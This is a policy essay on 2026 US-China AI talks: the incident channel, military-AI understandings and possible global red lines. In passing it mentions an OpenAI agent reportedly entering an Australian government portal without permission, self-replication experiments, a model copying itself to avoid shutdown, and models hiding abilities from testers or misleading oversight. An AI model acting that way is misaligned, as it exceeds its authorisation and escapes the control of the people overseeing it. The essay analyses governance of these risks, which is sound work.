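Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the technology "super intelligence" instead. The White House said that China had agreed to do the same, but news reports differ on what the agreement covered. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that it covered references to AI in general, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) gives much the same account. ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that it covered only the name of the dialogue.

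Chinese officials have not adopted the term in either sense. The State Council's text uses "AI" throughout, as does *Urgent* (2026), a short report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. In Chinese, the talks are called the 中美人工智能对话, which uses the ordinary word for artificial intelligence. A China Economic Net commentary used the same wording on 1 October. Three days after the summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was ready to hold talks through the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. China had used that name for the Geneva talks in 2024.

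The new term does occur once in Xinhua's Chinese account of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua reports that Trump suggested more cooperation in "farm products, energy, super intelligence and other fields" (农产品、能源、超级智能等领域). Xi's remarks in the same account refer to artificial intelligence (人工智能). Xinhua evidently knew the American term but used it only when reporting what Trump said.

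The public record does not support the White House's claim, and China's wording since then counts against it. Xi may still have accepted the word in private, or not objected to it.

The difference in wording can mislead readers because "superintelligence" already had a meaning. AI researchers use it for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, and 超级智能 has the same sense in Chinese. A researcher who read only the White House text could think that the two countries had set up talks about such systems, but Trump uses the term for AI in general. A Chinese reader of Xinhua's account could think that Trump had proposed cooperating on superintelligence as if it were an ordinary trade matter.

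### What counts as an incident?

The two governments agreed to create an alert system but did not specify what would trigger it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the American proposal as covering incidents that count as national security threats. ChinaTechNews uses the phrase "significant AI incidents". According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent later spoke of either side promptly warning the other about serious incidents involving its own models.

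These versions would give different results. ChinaTechNews reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. This was arguably a serious incident involving an American model, so under Bessent's description Washington might have warned Beijing. Under the narrower proposal Washington could have kept quiet, because the incident did not obviously threaten American or Chinese security.

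Open-weight models are harder still. If someone in a third country downloads a Chinese model, removes its safeguards and loses control of it, Beijing may learn of the incident only from the news. If a criminal gang uses the same model to break into a bank, the model has done what its user wanted. Washington might want a warning about the break-in, while Beijing might regard it as an ordinary crime. TC260 has used 失控 ("loss of control") both for AI that escapes human direction and for dangerous knowledge that reaches terrorists.

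The agreed sentence also doesn't oblige either side to use the channel. EconoTimes notes that nobody has said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. Berkowitz reports that some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. However, an AI emergency may be harder to recognise than a missile launch.

A Chinese commentary shows that people close to the talks had noticed these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the Chinese negotiations and published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* before the November round. It argues that the two countries must first settle what counts as a "major risk" (重大风险) and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control (严重失控). In its view, they should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens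 if a country fails to report one.

This proposal would go much further than the channel Bessent described because it includes a consequence for silence. It is not an official negotiating position, but it is unusual for a Chinese state-linked outlet to ask for a stricter US-China arrangement than American officials had proposed in public.

### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reports that by late October the two sides were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one result of the Shenzhen meeting. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

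After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition" of the minimum. The quotations come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregated report that converts its figures into yen, so the English wording may have been translated from Japanese.

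If the quotations are accurate, the headline about an agreement is too strong. Two people can both favor guardrails and have opposite ideas of what they are. A "minimum guardrail" could be a ban on releasing a model that helps build bioweapons, or it could just be a phone number to call when something goes wrong, and the two governments had already promised each other that in September.

### Military decisions

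Bessent announced a more definite result on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on keeping humans involved in the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as putting it in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
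- No "major military operation" should begin "without a human being involved".

Many warships have guns that can shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for an order, because a sailor would react too slowly. If the software that does this counts as AI, Bessent's first sentence would forbid it. His other two sentences probably would not, since a single defensive shot is hardly a major operation. So even the American account leaves unclear whether the limit covers every military decision or only major ones, and nobody has published a definition of "major".

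All three versions cover far more than nuclear weapons but require less of the people concerned than the Lima sentence does. The Lima sentence requires human "control", while Bessent spoke of humans being "involved". An officer who approves a list of 500 targets drawn up by an AI system, without time to check any of them, is involved in the attack, but it is much more doubtful that the officer controls it.

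Xinhua's Chinese account includes neither the "minimum guardrails" nor the military agreement. On AI, Xinhua reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks (人工智能安全风险) and ensure that AI always remains under human control. China has used this last phrase since 2023, and it could apply to weapons as much as to chatbots. But Xinhua presents it as Xi's view of what the countries should do, not as something the two leaders had agreed. The joint result Xinhua reports is a decision to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

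Official summit summaries always leave things out, so the subject may have come up even though it isn't mentioned. But in 2024 China published the sentence on nuclear weapons in its own account. If Xi had accepted a comparable sentence on military AI, the Chinese account would probably include it too. Most likely, the leaders discussed the idea, neither objected, and Bessent then described this as an agreement.

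### Did the November dialogue take place?

Both governments had promised another exchange on AI that autumn. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reported in September that Bessent expected officials to meet in Shenzhen in November and to seek a consensus on the main risks, including runaway AI agents (失控智能體). On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. A ministry spokeswoman suggested asking the department in charge.

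On 17 November the talks were still due, according to EconoTimes. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, but Xinhua did not mention a session of the dialogue itself, and neither did Bessent in the remarks that Reuters reported. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri. A caption in the article still describes the next dialogue as set for November.

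There is therefore no good evidence that a separate session took place in November. The White House could say that the leaders' conversation was the promised "exchange", but that would be harder to reconcile with Xinhua's English report, which referred to the dialogue's "next round". Officials may also have met without announcing it, but there is no account of such a meeting from which to take common wording.

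### Human control and "strong regulation"

Xi and Trump seem to disagree openly about AI. During the September visit, Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. BigGo Finance reported that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he opposed strong regulations meant "to control and suppress SI" and would not allow them.

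But Trump's rejection of strong regulation does not contradict Xi's aim of keeping people in control of AI. Someone can share that aim and still believe that strong regulation is the wrong way to achieve it, which is roughly what Bessent argued when he promised to keep human judgment in command. A government can also promise human control without regulating frontier models much, as China has mostly done so far, and Xi's phrase does not commit Beijing to any law that Trump has refused.

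The two governments also reacted similarly to American developers who asked for restraint, and each suspected that a limit on AI would benefit the other. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September, Trump dismissed fears about AI's threat to humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. ChinaTechNews reports that China's leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States.

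China and the United States disagree about who should make the rules. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three days after the Washington summit, a journalist asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs whether the new arrangement's narrow focus on safety and alerts meant that China was moving towards the American approach. Guo, speaking for the ministry, did not answer directly, but said that China had always wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI.

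Even if China and the United States agree on a text, it might not extend to other countries. China would like it to, and Yuyuan Tantian lists wider participation as one of three aims for the talks. But the White House accepted the talks on the understanding that they would stay between the two governments.

### What the governments could write together

The 2024 Lima sentence on nuclear weapons concerns weapons that the two governments own and a decision that their leaders make, so they could promise to keep that decision in human hands without involving anyone else. Frontier AI is built by private companies, so an equally exact sentence about it, for example that no developer may release a model able to copy itself unaided, would oblige both governments to give orders to their most valuable technology firms and check whether they obeyed. Trump has ruled out strong regulation, and Beijing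 has so far kept its warnings about loss of control in non-binding texts.

Both governments had words available for specific dangers. Bessent wanted to discuss runaway agents and biological weapons, and Yuyuan Tantian wanted to define serious loss of control. TC260 and Western developers describe these same dangers in their own documents. The governments could have named one of them in the September text as an example of an incident, but they wrote "risks and benefits", which covers every danger in this comparison without committing either side to the view that any of them is real.

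Lack of time may explain part of this. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that the schedule had been very tight and that both sides had left the specific questions for November. If so, the September text was a first draft. But the leaders then met in November and, by Trump's account, did not define the guardrails they said they wanted. Three days before they met, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, and the day after the summit Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Negotiators who see each other's models as the threat will find it hard to write down which incidents they would admit to.

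Abiri thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's offer to exchange best practices for testing is close to this, but it contains no requirement. Trump and Xi have another opportunity at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

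## Could one global red line rest on the shared wording?

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The G20 summit in Miami is also one of the last chances to meet that deadline. The call does not list specific red lines, because its organisers want scientists and diplomats to work those out together.

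### The Global Call and later appeals

Two non-profits, CeSIA and The Future Society, run the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its website lists more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations as signatories. The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, as well as the Beijing Academy of AI, two other institutes and the developer Z.AI. No leading American developer signed as an organisation, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed as an individual.

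The organisers hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and that the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva would develop them that July. But the New Delhi declaration relied on voluntary measures, and GDN Online reported that the Geneva meeting was not intended to produce a treaty. The next UN dialogue is in May 2027.

The campaign has also held six workshops in five countries. According to its website, the same six risks, including weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, came up at every one. This is weak evidence of a global consensus, since the participants were willing to spend a day discussing red lines. The website lists several governments and international bodies that sent representatives, but not China or the United States.

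Later appeals have asked for institutions more than for prohibitions. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that in September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they wanted developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first. This request is much narrower than the Global Call, but an inspector could check compliance more easily.

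UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the broadest appeal. In Barbados on 23 November, he gave countries a year to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). That year ends almost a year after the campaign's deadline. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

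### Four candidates

A global red line that both China and the United States could accept would have to meet five conditions:

1. **Present in state texts:** governments or state bodies on both sides have already written about the danger, so the line does not depend on scientists' statements alone.
2. **Definable:** two honest lawyers would usually agree on whether someone had crossed it.
3. **Checkable:** outsiders could find out.
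4. **Acceptable:** neither government would have to give up something it is determined to keep.
5. **Worth having:** the line would prevent something that might otherwise happen.

| Candidate | In state texts | Definable | Checkable | Acceptable | Worth having |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI control of nuclear use | Yes, in a joint sentence | Mostly | No | Yes, if narrow | Somewhat |
| No substantial weapons assistance | Yes, separately | Partly | Partly | Probably, for non-state actors | Yes |
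| No unapproved self-replication | Yes, as a danger | Mostly | Yes for open models; closed ones need access | Doubtful | Yes |
| No uncontrolled self-improvement | Yes, but vaguely | No | Hardly | No | Yes, perhaps most of all |

**Nuclear use.** The campaign's website says that China and the United States have already agreed not to delegate nuclear launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI. This overstates the agreement, because their 2024 Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

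Both governments have since declined to go further. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI. According to the United Nations, 118 countries voted in favour and nine voted against, among them the United States, Russia, Britain and France. China appears to have abstained, judging by a 2026 analysis from the Singaporean institute RSIS. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation had objected that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime".

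In a comparison reproduced by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, the researcher Alice Saltini finds that China, Russia and the United States all emphasise AI's role in supporting nuclear command decisions. A red line that covered early-warning systems would restrict something all three want to build, which is also a practical reason to keep the wording narrow.

Outsiders could hardly check even the narrow version, because no nuclear power will let a rival inspect its launch software. In December 2025, 76 experts discussed red lines in a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, a conference in London. The Future Society reports that they warned it will always be difficult to verify whether a person is really deciding or merely "rubber-stamping" what a machine recommends.

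Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's broader claim about military AI is no firmer. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why he thought both leaders could accept it. But neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

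TC260, the EU's code of practice, California's law and the Seoul ministerial statement, which the United States signed, all treat AI assistance with weapons as a danger. Nobody has defined "substantial" assistance, but negotiators could start from the existing treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Several participants in Athens wanted to apply those treaties to AI through court rulings because they feared a new treaty would be weaker.

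**Self-replication.** One of the campaign's examples is a ban on systems "capable of" replicating themselves without explicit human authorisation. Read literally, this would outlaw models that people already have at home. The Fudan experiments tested some of these models, and nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

A ban on letting a system copy itself without permission would be more realistic, but compliance would be harder to check for closed American models than for Chinese open-weight ones. Anyone can test an open-weight model on their own computer, whereas testing a closed model requires its developer's help. Beijing might reasonably refuse the ban for that reason.

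The Athens participants noted that companies already use AI to train and improve other AI systems. They thought any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary because it is a matter of degree. One of their proposals, which was quite precise, would ban systems that update their own weights in real time. But a laboratory could comply and still use a model with fixed weights to design the next one.

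Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more optimistic and argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop frontier AI. Even if they are right about the technology, a government that believes it is in a race will suspect its rival of cheating. The Athens participants expected governments to plead national security and call superficial oversight sufficient. Guterres had a similar worry, saying that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

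The nuclear line is the easiest to sign because the governments have mostly signed it already. It would be worth extending to other nuclear powers, but it would not restrict anything frontier developers do now. A line against weapons assistance is the strongest candidate overall, provided it covers only biological and chemical weapons and only help to non-state actors. That would be narrower than the scientists' Beijing line, which applied to governments too.

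### A draft sentence

The best source of common words is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which binds all UN members and which China and the United States both voted for. A red line could extend its ban on supporting non-state actors to AI:

> All states shall prevent AI systems (A) from providing support (B) to non-state actors that attempt (C) to develop, acquire, manufacture or use biological or chemical weapons (D).

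Apart from "AI systems", a term that both sides' official texts use, all the important words come from the resolution. The letters mark what negotiators would still have to settle:

- **A, which systems, and for how long?** If a company publishes a model's weights and a stranger removes the safeguards, the text does not say whether the state that allowed the release has broken its promise.
- **B, how much support?** Resolution 1540 forbids "any form of support". Applied to AI, that would cover an accurate answer to a school chemistry question. Negotiators would need a minimum and a baseline, such as what a person could do with an ordinary search engine. At the Athens Roundtable, participants suggested measuring manipulation by comparing people alone, people with AI and AI alone. Evaluators could use the same design here, with harmless substitute tasks.
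- **C, who has to know about the attempt?** A terrorist can pose as a student. If the rule applies only when the developer knows better, ignorance becomes a defence. If it applies regardless, a developer could break it by helping someone who seemed entirely innocent. Testing whether a model gives dangerous help to anyone who asks would avoid the question of motive.
- **D, which weapons?** Unlike the resolution, the draft omits nuclear weapons and missiles, because a tester would need secrets about weapon design that no government will share. China might want missiles restored.

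The largest gap is in checking compliance. The Security Council has a committee that reviews how states carry out Resolution 1540, but the committee has no inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspectors, but they were trained to look at factories and stockpiles. The United States would resist a new UN body for AI. When the General Assembly voted 117 to two, with China in favour, to approve a scientific panel on AI that only writes reports, the United States voted against it and called it "a significant overreach", according to Newsday.

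The Security Council may be a more promising place for the sentence, because China and the United States both have a veto there and neither would have to trust a majority. China would get the UN role it wants, and the United States could still block anything that went further. It is uncertain whether the Trump administration would see it this way.

In Venice in 2024, the IDAIS scientists proposed another way for states to verify one another's claims, using methods such as independent audits or mechanisms built into AI chips (reprinted in Gardels, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). Governments could then make access to their markets depend on compliance. Much of this technology still needed research, and the scientists asked for safety and verification funds that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

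### Can governments share a rule without sharing reasons?

A Chinese official might support the draft sentence to protect the party's hold on power, an American official to stop terrorists, and a scientist to protect humanity from extinction. They would not need to agree on which reason is best.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such arrangements "incompletely theorized agreements" in 1995. One of his examples is a law protecting endangered species, which people can support whether they value the animals for their own sake, for human benefit or on religious grounds. Arguing about first principles might only divide them.

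Sunstein also described a different kind of incomplete agreement, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. "AI must always remain under human control" is one such principle. Xi Jinping can say it, American officials can say something close to it, and they may still disagree about every actual system. The draft sentence is more concrete, which leaves less room for such disagreement, but the gaps at B and C still leave plenty of room for it.

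The philosopher John Rawls distinguished two kinds of agreement, and the distinction helps in judging whether an agreement will last. In an overlapping consensus, people with different moral and religious views each find reasons within their own view to support the same principles. A *modus vivendi* is a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. His example of a *modus vivendi* was religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe, which Catholics and Protestants at first accepted only because neither could win. The distinction fits rival states imperfectly, because Rawls was writing about citizens of one country.

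By this test, the red line on weapons looks more durable than a limit on self-improvement. Even with a commanding lead in AI, neither China nor the United States would want a terrorist group to have a new pathogen, so each has its own lasting reason to keep the rule. But each would accept a limit on self-improvement mainly to hold back the other, so a side that expected to win would have much less reason to comply.

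### When vague words hide a disagreement

One objection is that governments may agree on a sentence only because they read it differently, and find this out when the rule first matters. This happened with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to develop space-based missile defences. The wording caused little trouble while nobody had much to test. But in 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to build such defences, announced that the treaty allowed countries to develop and test systems based on new physical principles, such as lasers.

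The same treaty also shows that a clearer rule can at least tie a dispute to something both sides can see. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites spotted one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Moscow denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

Defenders of a vague first text can reply that precise limits can go out of date. A number chosen in 2023 for training compute or test scores might already be useless, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same computing power. Governments can interpret a vague sentence together as they learn, and a government accused of breaking it at least has to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines both approaches. Its main text defines the banned weapons by their purpose, while its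 annexes, which are easier to amend, list particular substances. The draft sentence could work the same way, with test methods in an annex that experts revise every year.

This reply works only if governments have a forum and enough time to settle disputes. The US-China incident channel does not yet have a definition of an incident, let alone a process for settling disputes about one. Time may also be short. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns in its *Preliminary Report* that once the evidence about AI's risks is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Two governments can argue about a radar for ten years, but if they first discover that they disagree about "support" after an attack with an engineered virus, it will be too late to prevent that attack.

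Diplomats could leave some gaps, such as the exact list of substances, for later. But they should settle before signing whether publishing a model's weights can break the rule, because they already know of models that raise the question, and China and the United States have opposite interests in the answer.

### One line or a short list?

A single red line is easier to negotiate and remember than several. But it also lets governments ignore everything it leaves out. A developer could advertise that it follows the weapons rule while building a system that escapes the developer's control.

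Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, make a case for a list that starts from a theory of how disasters happen. They call the five Beijing lines "somewhat ad hoc". In their own account, something triggers a failure, the AI system starts to cause harm, and the harm then spreads until it threatens humanity. They propose four lines that would interrupt this sequence, and say what each one leaves open:

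| Proposed line | Beijing lines it is meant to absorb | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| AI must not be able to bypass or mislead human oversight | Deception; power-seeking | Which decisions are "critical" |
| AI must not help anyone target the public on a mass scale without consent | None | When society has approved an exception |
| AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure without authorisation | Cyberattacks | Grey areas within any set of rules |
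| AI must not independently research technologies that do not benefit humanity | Self-replication and self-improvement; weapons | Which technologies those are |

Zeng works in Beijing and helps lead China's AI safety network, so this is a useful sign that Chinese experts do not treat the Beijing wording as final. But the new list is harder to turn into law than the old one. A system that answers a terrorist's questions is not doing independent research, so the fourth line does not cover the case on which governments agree most. The second line would cover some attacks aided in this way, but it would also restrict mass surveillance, so Beijing would find it very difficult to accept, and Washington probably would too.

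Zeng and colleagues' most persuasive point is that the line on oversight is the foundation for the others, because it makes enforcing them possible. The Beijing line on deception protects the other four in much the same way. The draft sentence therefore needs to be paired with at least a duty on developers to look for signs that a model is hiding its abilities from testers.

That is a reason to prefer one prohibition with supporting duties rather than a list of equal prohibitions. Campaigners can fit several bans into one sentence. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, for example, rules out systems that can self-replicate, self-improve, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators would still have to define each of these, and a dispute over self-improvement could delay agreement on the others. The Athens participants preferred to start with separate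 red lines on specific issues and spread them through national laws and procurement rules before attempting a treaty.

### Banning capabilities or banning uses

A ban on uses is easier to accept. It leaves companies free to build powerful systems and punishes those who misuse them, as most criminal law does. But it applies only after a system has been built, and it assumes that someone used the system on purpose, which doesn't fit the case of a model that copies itself to another server to avoid being shut down.

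A ban on capabilities applies before any harm occurs, but it also rules out useful systems. For example, the knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen more dangerous overlaps with the knowledge needed for a vaccine. Zeng and colleagues mix bans on capabilities with bans on acts. Their red line on oversight is that AI must not "possess the capability" to mislead people, which the best models probably already have. A very capable model could still obey their other three red lines by refraining from certain acts.

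The Venice scientists' proposal falls between these, because a dangerous ability would trigger duties without being forbidden in itself. It uses early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be approaching a red line. Below a threshold, a developer would need to do only limited testing. Above it, states could require independent experts to approve a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is unlikely to cause harm, before further training or release.

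This works well with the draft sentence for models that stay on a company's servers. The sentence prohibits a model from helping a terrorist, and the threshold determines how much proof the developer must provide beforehand. It works less well for open-weight models, because the developer can't control how they are used. For those models, a ban on uses would have to become a limit on which capabilities a developer may release, and China has more to lose from that than the United States.
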